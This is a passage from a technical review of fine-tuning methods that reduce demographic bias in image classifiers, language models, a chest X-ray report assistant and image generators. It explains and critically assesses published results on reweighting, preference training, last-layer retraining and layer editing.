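| The same, plus word embeddings | 31.68% | 90.18 | 60.89 | 70.54 |
| All | 100% | 91.22 | 61.41 | 70.40 |

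Layer normalisation rescales the features inside each layer, and position embeddings encode each word's position in the text. Training these two parts gave the best combined score while changing less than 1% of the weights.

The improvement was small, however. The stereotype score fell from 11.93 points above the ideal to 11.04 points above it, which closed about 7% of the gap. More than a third of the rise in the combined score came from the language score, which Gira and colleagues think rose because their training sentences resembled those in the test.

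The results also reflected what the dataset covered. About a third of it came from WinoBias, which deals with gender and professions. In the best model, the stereotype score fell from 62.67 to 60.34 for gender and from 63.97 to 61.17 for professions, but rose from 60.35 to 61.38 for race.

### Reweighting the examples that cause the gap

Engineers can also leave the training examples as they are and change how much each one counts. FairIF chooses the weights with influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one example counted slightly more. Let θ be the trained weights, ℓ(z_i, θ) the loss on example z_i, and ε_i the extra weight given to that example. Then

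change in θ ≈ −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z_i, θ) · ε_i

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the example's loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. With this formula, engineers don't have to retrain the network once for every example. They can use the change in θ to predict the change in the gap between groups.

Suppose the gap is 24 points. Adding one unit of weight to the first example would narrow the gap by 4 points, and adding one to the second would narrow it by 2, but adding one to the third would widen it by 2. Changing the three weights by +4, +2 and −2 units should close the gap, since 16 + 4 + 4 = 24. Other combinations would also work, but FairIF penalises large changes because the estimate is reliable only for small ones.

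FairIF reweights the training data to reduce the gaps between groups in both classes at once, so it aims at equalized odds. It then trains the network again. Only a small validation set needs group labels. FairIF is a borderline case of fine-tuning, because it uses the biased model mainly to diagnose the data, and the second round of training need not start from that model's weights.

Wang and colleagues tested it on two face datasets, measuring the equal opportunity gap, the difference between groups in accuracy on the positive class. On FairFace, the gap between white and Black people fell from 6.1 points to about 1, while accuracy went from 86.68% to 86.63%. On CelebA, the gap between the sexes fell from 49.8 points to 31.5, compared with 34.8 for the best of four rival methods, and accuracy went from 95.41% to 95.37%.

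One of the published CelebA figures must be wrong. The average of the gaps in the two classes reportedly fell to 12.2 points, but a gap of 31.5 points in one class would make the average at least 15.7.

The weights FairIF gives to training examples look sensible. On CelebA, it gave more weight to blond men, who are rare in the data, and less to blond women, although it had no sex labels for the training pictures. Results were weaker in other tests. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the equal opportunity gap fell only from 22.0 to 21.8 points. With two larger pretrained networks, the CelebA gap shrank by less than a tenth.

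There is also a mathematical guarantee for new data, but it is loose. It limits the expected gap to the gap on the validation set, plus a term for the flexibility of the network, plus

3 √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

where m is the number of validation examples and 1 − δ is the level of confidence. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, this last term alone is about 13 points, more than twice the original gap on FairFace.

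### Searching for fairer weights

A third option keeps the data and changes the objective. Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020), in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, start from a trained network and a dataset, and look for new weights that maximise

score = balanced accuracy if bias < 0.05, otherwise 0

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, and the bias can be any measure of the difference between groups. Ordinary training cannot maximise this score directly because it follows gradients, and a measure that counts yes-or-no decisions doesn't change smoothly with the weights. The researchers proposed three workarounds.

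Random perturbation multiplies every weight by a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. It repeats this many times, picks the best cut-off for a "yes" decision each time, and keeps the version with the highest score.

Layer-by-layer optimisation guides the search with a set of decision trees, which learn from the weights tried so far and predict which ones to try next. Searching all the weights together this way would take too long, so the method works on one layer at a time.

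Adversarial fine-tuning trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the bias in a small batch of examples from the model's features. The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient training can lower it. The model's loss is

loss = prediction loss × max(1, 1 + λ(|estimated bias| − ε + δ))

where ε is the limit on bias, δ is a safety margin and λ sets how strict the method is. With ε at 0.05, δ at 0.01 and λ at 50, an estimated bias of 0.14 multiplies the loss by 6. Below 0.04, the model trains as usual. Fine-tuning can therefore involve a second network after all, but engineers discard the critic when training ends.

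Savani and colleagues compared these methods with three that alter a model's decisions without changing its weights, including Hardt and colleagues' random adjustment. They used three datasets of personal records (criminal defendants, incomes and bank customers) as well as CelebA. Changing the weights worked considerably better, sometimes even on the fairness measure the other method was designed to improve. The comparison somewhat favoured the new methods, because they optimised the score the researchers used to judge the results. On CelebA, adversarial fine-tuning tended to do better than the two searches, which suggests that searching without gradients works less well on larger networks.

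One explanation for why random changes help is that networks with almost the same accuracy can differ widely in bias, so a random search may find a fairer one nearby. In another of their experiments, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting point. On the bank data, the standard deviation across the networks was 0.2 percentage points for accuracy but 5.1 points for the equal opportunity gap between age groups.

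The search can also pick a network that is fair only on the data used for the search. Savani and colleagues had trouble keeping bias below the limit on test data when a dataset had few rows, although regularisation helped. Cherepanova and colleagues found the same kind of overfitting with fairness penalties.

### Removing demographic information from a medical assistant

More recent work applies a fairness objective to models that write text. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) trained an assistant that writes reports on chest X-rays. These reports rarely contain words like "he" or "she", so swapping or counting gendered words wouldn't help. But a network can infer a patient's age, sex or race from the image and may use this as a shortcut when detecting disease.

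FairLLaVA reduces the mutual information between the model's internal features and these attributes, meaning how much the features reveal about them. A small classifier φ learns to guess the attribute a from the features h. The penalty then compares two averages:

penalty = average of log φ(a_i | h_i) − average of log φ(a_i | h_j), with j ≠ i

The first average measures how well the classifier predicts patients' attributes from their own features, and the second measures how well it predicts them from other patients' features. If half the patients are women and the classifier always assigns 80% probability to the correct sex, the penalty is about 0.69. If the features contain no information about sex and the classifier can only assign 50% to each, both averages are equal and the penalty is zero.

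FairLLaVA first trains only the layer that passes image features to the 7-billion-weight language model, using the ordinary language loss. The second stage adds the penalty and trains that layer together with a LoRA correction to the language model. Each step of this stage first improves the classifier, then holds it fixed while the penalty and the language loss update the layer and the correction. FairLLaVA therefore adapts a general-purpose model rather than repairing a model already trained to write reports.

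The table compares FairLLaVA with LLaVA-Rad, an existing assistant for X-ray reports, on the MIMIC-CXR dataset. RadGraph measures whether a report names the right findings and relates them correctly, and GREEN penalizes clinically significant errors. Higher scores are better on both. Each gap is the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups.

| Measure and model | Race gap | Age gap | Sex gap | Overall score |
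|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph, LLaVA-Rad | 6.20 | 19.97 | 2.23 | 29.80 |
| RadGraph, FairLLaVA | 3.50 | 5.60 | 0.47 | 28.52 |
| GREEN, LLaVA-Rad | 8.02 | 16.91 | 2.29 | 35.82 |
| GREEN, FairLLaVA | 9.97 | 12.29 | 1.80 | 34.32 |

Five of the six gaps shrank, but the race gap in GREEN grew, and both overall scores fell slightly. The race gaps are uncertain because a single small group can determine them, and the test data included 1,381 samples from white patients but only 77 from Asian patients and 51 from Hispanic patients. On PadChest, a second collection of X-rays, the age gap in GREEN fell only from 31.5 to 30.5 points.

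Bhosale and colleagues mostly report a different figure, the overall score divided by one plus the gap. It combines accuracy and equality, but it is very sensitive to small gaps. A model with a score of 20 and a gap of 0.1 gets 18.2, while a model with a score of 35 and a gap of 1 gets only 17.5. The separate scores and gaps are easier to interpret.

Training the classifier alongside the model proved important. For comparison, the researchers built an adversarial method that trained the model against a fixed, previously trained classifier. With this method, the overall GREEN score fell sharply to 9.36, which they attribute to the model losing medical knowledge along with the demographic information.

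### How preference training amplifies a bias

Chat models get much of their behaviour from preference training. Human annotators choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the model learns to produce answers like the ones they chose. If annotators tend to favour something unrelated to quality, such as a certain kind of name, the model learns to favour it too.

In a common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), engineers keep a copy of the model from before this training as a reference. Write π for the model's probability of an answer and π_ref for the reference's. For a winning answer w and a losing answer l, the loss is

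loss = −log σ(u), where u = β log( π(w) / π_ref(w) ) − β log( π(l) / π_ref(l) )

The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability, and β controls how close the model stays to the reference.

Suppose annotators favour answers signed with a woman's name by 1 unit of log-odds. Given two equally good answers, they choose the one with the woman's name 73% of the time. If the model treats the name as a sign of quality, its odds of using a woman's name grow by a factor of e^(1/β). With β at 0.3, that factor is 28, and a model that used women's names half the time would then use them 97% of the time.

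Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) showed this amplification in *BA-DPO* with sixty simulated annotators. They signed a collection of answers with first names associated with women or men and with Black or white people. The annotators then voted, with an average bias of about 1 towards women's names and towards names associated with Black people. After ordinary DPO, a model that had used both kinds of name about equally put at least 96% of the probability on the favoured kind.

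The mechanism might help explain why post-training increased the advantages of women and Black candidates in Wang, Shen and Thaler's hiring tests. The simulation can't confirm that, because the researchers chose the direction and strength of the bias.

### Correcting for the annotators' bias

BA-DPO, short for bias-adjusted DPO, adds a number θ_k for the bias of each annotator k, or one number for all of them. The loss becomes

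loss = −log σ(u + b), where b = θ_k × (1 if only the winner has the attribute, −1 if only the loser has it, 0 otherwise)

Training estimates θ_k together with the model's weights. When the bias already explains a vote, the model learns less from it. At the start of training u is zero, so a comparison affects the model in proportion to σ(−b). With θ_k at 1, a vote for the woman's name has a weight of 0.27 and a vote against it 0.73. If the answers are equally good, 73% of the votes are for the woman's name and 27% go against it, so their effects cancel. Ordinary DPO weights all these votes at 0.5, which leaves a net push towards women's names.

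The table shows the probability, in per cent, that each model assigned to the favoured names. The researchers trained all 0.5 billion weights of Qwen2.5 and used LoRA for Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion.

| Training | Qwen: women's names | Qwen: Black names | Llama: women's names | Llama: Black names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 49.8 | 51.7 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
| DPO | 96.4 | 99.1 | 96.7 | 98.6 |
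| BA-DPO, one shared number | 54.9 | 60.8 | 49.2 | 55.5 |

BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift that DPO caused, and answer quality, as judged by a separate model, did not fall. Correction was weakest for race in the smaller model. A third of the simulated annotators had the opposite bias on race, so the votes partly cancelled out and the method underestimated the average bias.

These conditions favour BA-DPO, because the simulated votes follow the formula it assumes. Ferrara and colleagues know of no public dataset in which identified annotators judge answers that carry signs of gender or race, so with 227 real annotators they could test only length and formatting. DPO made Qwen's answers 96 tokens longer (a token is a word or part of one), and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. Removing all of it might not be right, since longer answers are sometimes better.

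The theory has the same ambiguity. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes can show how annotators' biases differ, but not the level of bias they share. If everyone prefers answers with a certain attribute, the votes are equally consistent with a shared bias and with the attribute making answers better, so someone has to decide which it is. By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute as common as it was in the reference model, which prevents a new bias but leaves an old one in place. Engineers can instead set a target rate, and the researchers used one to restore equal use of both kinds of name in a model that DPO had already biased.

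Preference training can also be used to remove bias from a model. BiasDPO, published in 2024, trains on pairs of texts in which the less biased one is always preferred, on the assumption that the labels are right and the model is biased. Ferrara and colleagues contrast it with their own method, BA-DPO, which assumes that the labels themselves are biased.

### Rewarding an image generator for variety

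Bias in an image generator can only be judged across many pictures. A hundred pictures of doctors without a single woman suggest a bias, even though any one of them would be unobjectionable. In *HoloFair*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore reward each picture according to the others that the model generates for the same prompt. Their method, Fair-GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

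For each prompt, the model generates N pictures, and classifiers label the gender, age group and race of the person shown. If N_k of the pictures fall into category k, each of them gets a basic reward of

r_k = log( (N − N_k) / N_k )

with a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero. If eight of ten pictures show men, each picture of a man gets log(2/8), or −1.39, and each picture of a woman gets +1.39. With five equally common racial groups, every picture would get log 4, even though nothing needs correcting. The method therefore subtracts the average over the categories, which makes the reward zero when all groups are equally common. It then adds up the rewards for the three attributes. A penalty for moving too far from the original model protects image quality.

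Chen and colleagues trained LoRA corrections for two versions of Stable Diffusion. They measured variety by normalised entropy, which is 1 when all categories are equally common and 0 when every picture is in the same category. For gender, an 80–20 split scores 0.72. The table combines the scores for gender, age and race. The last column covers nine descriptions used in prompts, such as "professional" and "aggressive", and gives a score near the lowest of the nine.

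| Model | Neutral prompts | Prompts with descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.671 | 0.640 |
| With Fair-GRPO | 0.859 | 0.723 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.732 | 0.371 |
| Fine-tuned on portraits | 0.755 | 0.472 |
| With Fair-GRPO | 0.822 | 0.558 |

Fair-GRPO improved variety more than ordinary fine-tuning on portraits did, and reduced image quality less. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Fair-GRPO lowered a visual appeal score from 5.79 to 5.76, while fine-tuning on portraits lowered it to 5.34. Fair-GRPO's training used only neutral prompts, but variety also improved for prompts with loaded descriptions.

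The main weakness is that the same classifiers supply the reward and measure the result. A model could learn to make pictures that the classifiers label as varied but people don't. Chen and colleagues argue against this possibility because the fairness score rose with the reward, but both depend on those classifiers. The classifiers got gender, age and race all correct for 89.7% of 518 generated pictures, so the improvement is probably real, though its exact size is less certain.

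The target is also debatable, because equal numbers from five racial groups match neither the world's population nor any country's. The formula allows other targets, but someone has to choose one.

### Biases that nobody has looked for

The methods in this section support a common objection to fine-tuning, that it can correct only biases someone has already found and has data for. Engineers have to choose which groups appear in a curated dataset, which attributes to label and which features of an answer to treat as irrelevant. When Ferrara and colleagues specified only one of the two biases in the signatures for BA-DPO, the other stayed in the model, and even the specified one was only partly removed.

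Correcting one bias can strengthen another. Ferrara and colleagues tested R-DPO, an earlier method that penalises long answers. With the penalty at its published strength, R-DPO cut answers to an average of 138 tokens. But 70% of the answers used formatting such as headings and lists, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO. The annotators liked both length and formatting, so when the penalty discouraged length, training favoured formatting more.

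Some evidence weakens the objection. Fair-GRPO's improvement carried over to descriptions absent from its training prompts, and FairIF needs group labels only for a small validation set. Bhosale and colleagues found that existing networks could supply missing sex labels for X-rays with an AUC of at least 0.95. But in each case someone had already decided that gender, race or age mattered, so these results make it easier to correct known biases in new settings but don't help discover unknown ones.

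The objection also applies to distillation and add-on modules. Training a student with MFD requires knowing each person's group, and DAM needs a separate adapter for each attribute. The objection therefore gives little reason to prefer them, but it is a strong reason to test a repaired model on more attributes than the repair targeted.

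## How much of the network has to change

Bias can come from a classifier's backbone or its final layer. If the backbone extracts everything a fair prediction requires but the final layer weights it wrongly, replacing the final layer's few thousand weights is enough. If the backbone mixes the useful information with the protected attribute so thoroughly that no final layer can separate them, the repair has to change the backbone's features.

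In the Waterbirds task, for example, suppose the backbone outputs two numbers, one for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. The final layer computes 0.4 × bird + 0.6 × background and classifies anything above zero as a waterbird. A waterbird on land scores −0.2 and is misclassified, but changing the weights to 1 and 0 corrects every such error. If the backbone instead outputs only the original weighted sum, waterbirds have the values 1 and −0.2, landbirds have −1 and 0.2, and no cut-off separates the two groups.

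### Retraining the final layer

Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson made the case for the small repair in 2022. Their method, deep feature reweighting, has four steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Take labelled examples that the network did not see in training, with equal numbers from every group.
3. Freeze the backbone, discard the final layer and compute the features of these examples.
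4. Train a new final layer on the features with the ordinary classification loss.

In ResNet-50, a common image network, a final layer for two classes has 4,098 of about 25 million weights.

The fairness version, which Mao and colleagues described in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, keeps the balanced data and adds a fairness penalty. Sulaiman and Roy ran it on ResNet-18 as the baseline for their own method, The Fairness Stitch. On CelebA, the network predicted hair colour, and the balanced set had 1,569 pictures for each combination of sex and hair colour. On UTKFace, it predicted whether people were over 35. Sex was the protected attribute in both tasks. The table gives balanced accuracy on new pictures, followed by the equalized odds gap, which compares the sexes' true and false positive rates. Both are in per cent.

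| Repair | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3 / 58.6 | 80.3 / 14.3 |
| Final layer fine-tuned | 87.6 / 11.0 | 79.6 / 6.2 |
| The Fairness Stitch | 87.4 / 8.1 | 79.3 / 5.8 |

When the training objective was instead to help the worst-served group, fine-tuning the final layer raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 18.3% to 80.0%. This changed about 1,000 of the network's 11 million weights, so the backbone must already have contained most of what was needed to recognise blond men.

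Even a repair this small can overfit. On UTKFace, the equalized odds gap after fine-tuning was 0.5 points on the training pictures but 6.2 on new ones. Part of the balanced set came from pictures that the backbone had already learned to classify almost perfectly, so a penalty had little to correct. Deep feature reweighting avoids this by using only held-out examples.

### Stitching in an extra layer

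Sulaiman and Roy present their results as a challenge to last-layer fine-tuning. They argue that the final layer retains little information about the input, and therefore little of the bias. Their method, The Fairness Stitch, adapts model stitching, in which researchers use a trainable layer to join the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. In their version, both parts come from the same biased network, and training changes only the new layer between the backbone and the final layer.

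However, the new layer is linear, and so is the final layer after it. If h holds the features, Z the new layer's weights and W the frozen final layer's weights, then

W(Zh) = (WZ)h

An engineer could replace the final layer's weights with the product WZ and get exactly the same predictions. Last-layer retraining can therefore produce any classifier that the Fairness Stitch can, so the Fairness Stitch's results are not evidence that debiasing requires changing earlier layers.

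Z has about 262,000 weights and starts from random values, so any real advantage has to come from how training proceeds. The measured advantage of 2.9 points is also small, and could be a difference of about five pictures, since the CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men.

### Why last-layer retraining works

In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues reported that retraining the final layer could help even when the held-out examples were a random portion of the training data, in which small groups were just as underrepresented. They called this a "free lunch". If the effect were real, training a network and then retraining its final layer on held-out examples would itself reduce bias, whatever the data.

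Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested two explanations for why retraining the last layer works. The first, which they originally expected to confirm, was based on neural collapse, in which the features of all the training examples in a class can shrink towards the class average late in training. The largest group dominates that average, so a final layer trained on these features would be biased. Features of held-out examples do not collapse, so a new final layer trained on them might learn the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. In some settings, theory links that boundary to better worst-group accuracy.

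To measure collapse, the researchers compared the spread of features within classes with the spread between them:

NC₁ = (1/K) · tr(Σ_within Σ_between†)

Here K is the number of classes, the two Σ matrices measure the spreads, † denotes a generalised inverse and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Full collapse would bring NC₁ to zero.

On Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments (a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity), NC₁ fell in the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The margin part of the explanation failed too. The new final layer had still not reached the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. The correlation between a group's smallest margin and its test accuracy never exceeded 0.53, and on CivilComments it was close to zero.

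The second explanation was that retraining helps when the held-out data are better balanced than the training data. To test this, Hill and colleagues deleted examples until the small groups were 5% to 100% of the size of the large ones. They varied this ratio separately for the first training run and the retraining, and kept the amount of data in each stage constant. To make the comparison fair, they added the held-out examples to the ordinary networks' training data.

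Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data had the better ratio, and lowered it when they had the worse one. The worst-group accuracies of retrained and ordinary networks were strongly correlated, at 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments. The correlation averaged about 0.75 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI, where the pattern is less regular. With the datasets' natural imbalance and no balancing of any kind, retraining never clearly improved worst-group accuracy.

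Hidden balancing explains the earlier successes. In the "free lunch" experiments, the original networks for CelebA and CivilComments were trained with a balancing method that lowers worst-group accuracy on those datasets, so retraining had more room to improve it. For Waterbirds, the held-out pictures came from a better-balanced validation set. Another method, automatic feature reweighting, weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the original model's probability for the correct class. With γ at 4, an example with p at 0.10 counts 30 times as much as one with p at 0.95. Since the model does worst on small groups, this weighting balances the groups without group labels.

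Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size, so equal groups are not always best. The balancing method also matters, since on CelebA deleting surplus examples worked better than repeating the rare ones or giving them more weight.

These experiments compare the two approaches under matched conditions, and they support retraining only the final layer. At a given ratio, this gave much the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network. In another test on CelebA, one way of weighting the classes had produced a network with very poor worst-group accuracy. Retraining its final layer on class-balanced data raised that accuracy to the level of the best ordinary network, which shows that the backbone had learned adequate features despite the network's poor predictions.

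But all these backbones were first pretrained on broad data, ImageNet for images and books and Wikipedia for text, so they may have had useful features before they were trained on the task. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that no substantial theory explains why networks learn useful features alongside spurious ones. The yellow-square experiment by Salman and colleagues is a counterexample, since the bias persisted as long as the backbone stayed frozen.

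### Repairing selected weights in the final layer

*FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) changes even less of the network. It looks for the individual weights that contribute most to the unequal treatment and alters only those.

In their worked example, a network classifies ten people as male or female and gets four wrong, three of the five women and one of the five men. If errors were unrelated to sex, women's errors would make up 20% of all cases, but they make up 30%. Men's errors make up 10%. The ratio between the two groups is 3, and the same calculation for correct answers gives 2. Each weight then gets the score

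score = 3 × g(women, wrong) / (1 + g(men, wrong)) − 2 × g(women, right) / (1 + g(men, right))

where g measures the weight's influence on the cases in brackets. The method computes one score from the weight's effect on the loss and another from its effect on the output. It selects the weights that no other weight beats on both.

A search then tries many new values for the selected weights and keeps those that most improve a chosen fairness measure. The search ignores accuracy, so it can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Openja and colleagues nevertheless report that, on four image datasets and four tables of personal records, the method improved fairness more consistently than earlier repair methods while preserving accuracy.

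They target the final layer because it is most directly connected to the decision and because searching it takes less computation. They also cite earlier methods that improved fairness by acting on a network's output. These are good reasons to start there, but they don't establish that the deeper layers are sound.

### Frozen and fully trained vision backbones

Engineers can also freeze a backbone and train new features on top of it. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) did this in *FAIRSPLIT* with CLIP and with DINOv2, another family of general-purpose vision models. They also applied the method to a vision transformer with all its weights trainable.

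FairSplit divides the features into a fair part, which the final layer uses, and a sensitive part, which it ignores. For each feature, the method measures the spread among people with the same label, V_label, and the spread among people with the same protected attribute, V_attribute. The feature goes into the fair part if

V_attribute / (V_label + V_attribute) > 0.5

If V_label is 2 and V_attribute is 6, the result is 0.75 and the final layer can use the feature. A penalty reduces the statistical dependence between the fair part and the attribute, while a reward increases the dependence between the sensitive part and the attribute. The penalty alone cut the gap between the sexes in positive predictions from 52.8 points to 26.6 for a fully trained ResNet-18 that predicted attractiveness on CelebA. With the split, the gap was 18.3 points.

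For the frozen backbones, the researchers trained a three-layer projection that turns the backbone's output into 256 new features. They trained it to recognise high cheekbones, then froze it and trained only a new final layer to predict whether someone was young, without using sex labels. The vision transformer instead learned directly to predict whether people in FairFace, another face dataset, were at least 30. The table gives DEO_A between the sexes in percentage points. DEO_A is half the summed gap that Shkabrii and colleagues report.

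| Backbone | Trained part | Ordinary training | FairSplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | All weights | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| CLIP, transformer version | Projection and final layer | 11.8 | 2.4 |
| CLIP, ResNet version | Projection and final layer | 14.7 | 4.3 |
| DINOv2 | Projection and final layer | 17.7 | 3.6 |

Each row compares ordinary training and FairSplit fairly, because both used the same architecture. The first row can't be compared fairly with the others, since the pictures, tasks and backbones all differ. The similar reductions, of 71% to 80%, show that training the backbone isn't always necessary, though it might still have helped.

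The projection also has much more capacity than a final layer. Its last two matrices alone hold about 655,000 weights, and its nonlinear steps can separate features that a linear layer cannot, including the mixed values in the Waterbirds example. A second final layer could use the projection's features fairly without further correction, an advantage that last-layer retraining doesn't offer. But a nonlinear classifier could still recover people's sex from the fair part.

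For vision models, retraining the final layer on balanced data is a sensible first fix when the backbone was pretrained on broad data and the bias comes from unbalanced task data. If worst-group accuracy stays low, the next thing to try is adding a nonlinear module or training deeper layers.

### Small modules and full fine-tuning in language models

The most direct comparison for language models is *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, by Xie and Lukasiewicz. They trained BERT and the smallest GPT-2 on the same swapped Wikipedia text in four ways. The first was full fine-tuning. The second trained an adapter in every layer, with about 304,000 weights in total. The third, prefix tuning, trained about 295,000 weights, as vectors added to the attention step of every layer, where the model combines information from different words.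 The fourth, prompt tuning, added such vectors only at the input and trained 12,288 weights.

The table gives gender stereotype scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, where 50 is ideal, followed by GPT-2's perplexity on ordinary text, where lower is better.

| Trained part | BERT: CrowS-Pairs / StereoSet | GPT-2: CrowS-Pairs / StereoSet | GPT-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 / 60.3 | 56.9 / 62.7 | 29.7 |
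| All weights | 56.1 / 56.4 | 55.9 / 61.9 | 81.8 |
| Adapters | 51.7 / 56.0 | 52.3 / 60.3 | 35.3 |
| Prefix | 53.6 / 57.8 | 54.7 / 61.4 | 31.4 |
| Prompt | 57.6 / 58.1 | 54.1 / 61.3 | 30.6 |

Adapters did best on all four bias scores, though they have less than 0.3% as many weights as the model. Prefix tuning trained almost as many weights as adapters but reduced bias less, so the amount of change was not the only factor. Xie and Lukasiewicz relate this to earlier evidence that changes are more effective after a layer's feed-forward step, which processes each word separately, than in its attention step.

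Full fine-tuning may have been a weak baseline, though. It nearly tripled GPT-2's perplexity, which suggests overfitting or poor training settings. The result shows that a small module can be enough for these tests, but not that full fine-tuning is necessarily worse.

Racial and religious bias were harder to reduce. The original module sizes didn't work, so Xie and Lukasiewicz made the adapters 12 to 24 times wider, and even then the results were erratic. Every method increased BERT's CrowS-Pairs score for religion, from 62.9 to 65.3 with full fine-tuning, 68.0 with adapters and 83.1 with prompt tuning, which indicates more bias. GPT-2's score for race rose from 59.7 to 61.3 with adapters and to 60.0 with full fine-tuning.

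If the small modules had failed only for lack of capacity, full fine-tuning should have succeeded in these cases. Xie and Lukasiewicz instead attribute the failures to the swapped text, because their word lists for race and religion were shorter than the one for gender and had more ambiguous words. The one clear exception is GPT-2's score for religion, which went from 62.9 to 54.9 with full fine-tuning but only to 62.1 with adapters. But that subset has just 105 examples, and on StereoSet full fine-tuning made religious bias slightly worse.

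### Editing only the layers that carry the bias

Another approach is to find which part of the network produces the bias and change only that part. *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2023) introduced DAMA, a method that does this for gender bias in LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta with 7 to 65 billion weights.

They gave the models sentence openings about professions and subtracted the probability that the next word was "she" from the probability that it was "he". They then fitted this difference, y, to ratings that people had given each profession:

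y = a_s · x_s + a_f · x_f + b

Here x_s is the rating for stereotypical gender, as in "lifeguard", and x_f is the rating for gender that is part of a word's meaning, as in "actress". A fair model should have a_s near zero but keep a high a_f.

To locate the bias, the researchers ran each sentence normally and stored the output of every layer. They ran it again with random noise added to the profession word, which hid the profession from the model. They then repeated the noisy run, restoring one stored feed-forward output at a time, and measured how much of the bias returned. In the 7-billion-weight model, the most bias returned when they restored outputs in the lowest layers at the profession word and in layers 18 to 25 at the last word. They chose to edit the upper layers because these seemed to carry less of the factual gender information.

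The edit finds 256 directions in a layer's output that are most closely related to the choice between "he", "she" and "they", and removes them. If W is the layer's output matrix and P_c projects onto those directions, the new matrix is

W′ = (I − P_c)W

The model keeps its architecture and size. The researchers edited nine of the 32 layers in the smallest LLaMA. For comparison, they trained a LoRA correction to predict a randomly chosen pronoun. The WinoBias gap in the table is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that go against it.

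| Version | a_s | a_f | WinoBias gap | StereoSet (gender) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.235 | 0.320 | 40.3 | 71.9 | 26.1 |
| DAMA | −0.005 | 0.038 | 31.5 | 69.3 | 28.9 |
| LoRA | 0.144 | 0.261 | 34.4 | 62.9 | 51.1 |

DAMA eliminated the stereotype effect in the sentences it was designed for, including sentences about professions it had not used. It also removed 88% of the factual effect, so the model lost much of its ability to link a word like "actress" to "she". Most of the bias remained on the other two tests. Either those biases depend on other parts of the network, or they involve more than the choice of a pronoun. DAMA reduced the stereotype effect by only 26% to 60% in the larger models.

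LoRA did better than DAMA on StereoSet but damaged the model's general ability. This is weak evidence for editing only a few layers, because DAMA's objective included a term for preserving predictions on unrelated text, while LoRA was trained only to predict a random pronoun. Limisiewicz and colleagues also found that editing the last two layers made both bias and perplexity worse. Those layers tend to counteract bias in the original model, so advice to start with the last layers of an image classifier may not apply to language models.

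Newer work has not settled the question. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) gives some support to editing particular layers, since the units linked to bias in Olmo 3 stayed in mostly the same layers throughout post-training. Ferrara and colleagues got similar results with BA-DPO whether they trained all the weights of a small Qwen model or a LoRA correction for a larger Llama, but the models differ too much for a direct comparison.

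### An experiment that would decide

For vision, researchers could take one biased, task-trained network and repair it several times with the same balanced data and loss, training first only the final layer, then a nonlinear module, then the last few layers, and finally all the weights. They would put equal effort into tuning each repair. If training more than the final layer did not further improve worst-group accuracy on new people, the features were already sound. The experiment should include backbones with a known bias from pretraining, because small repairs are most likely to fail on them.

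The same comparison for language models would need to apply LoRA corrections of several ranks and full fine-tuning to a current chat model, using the same training examples for each. Researchers should compare the resulting versions at equal performance on ordinary tasks, so that they don't mistake a damaged model for a fair one. They should also test for racial and religious bias with better data, and measure bias in long free-text answers as well as in pronouns and single words.

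## Whether the bias is removed or hidden, and whether the repair lasts

After a repair, a network that screens job applicants may pass qualified men and women equally often. Its features may no longer reveal an applicant's sex, or they may still reveal it but the final layer doesn't use it. Networks of these two kinds can't be distinguished by testing their decisions, but they may behave very differently after further training.

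### Three claims about a repaired model

People who say that a repair removed a bias can mean any of the following:

- The outputs are equal, so the model treats the groups alike on the test data.
- The internal features no longer carry the attribute, so no classifier could work it out from them.
- The attribute can no longer affect decisions, even on unusual inputs or after a small change to the model.

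Suppose the last features in a screening network are experience e and sex s, where s is +1 for men and −1 for women, and the final layer computes 1 × e + 0 × s. Equally experienced men and women get the same score. But the features still include sex, so changing the second weight from 0 to 0.5 would give every man a one-point advantage over an equally experienced woman. If the features contained only e, and experience were unrelated to sex, no new final layer could favour either sex.

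Whether features carry an attribute also depends on the layer, because a language model that reads an applicant's name has that name in its first layer. DEO and bias scores measure outputs, while the leakage tests Kumar and colleagues ran on their modules examine features. Researchers have to change the model or its internal states to find out whether it could use an attribute that its features still carry.

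### Why a fair model may need the attribute

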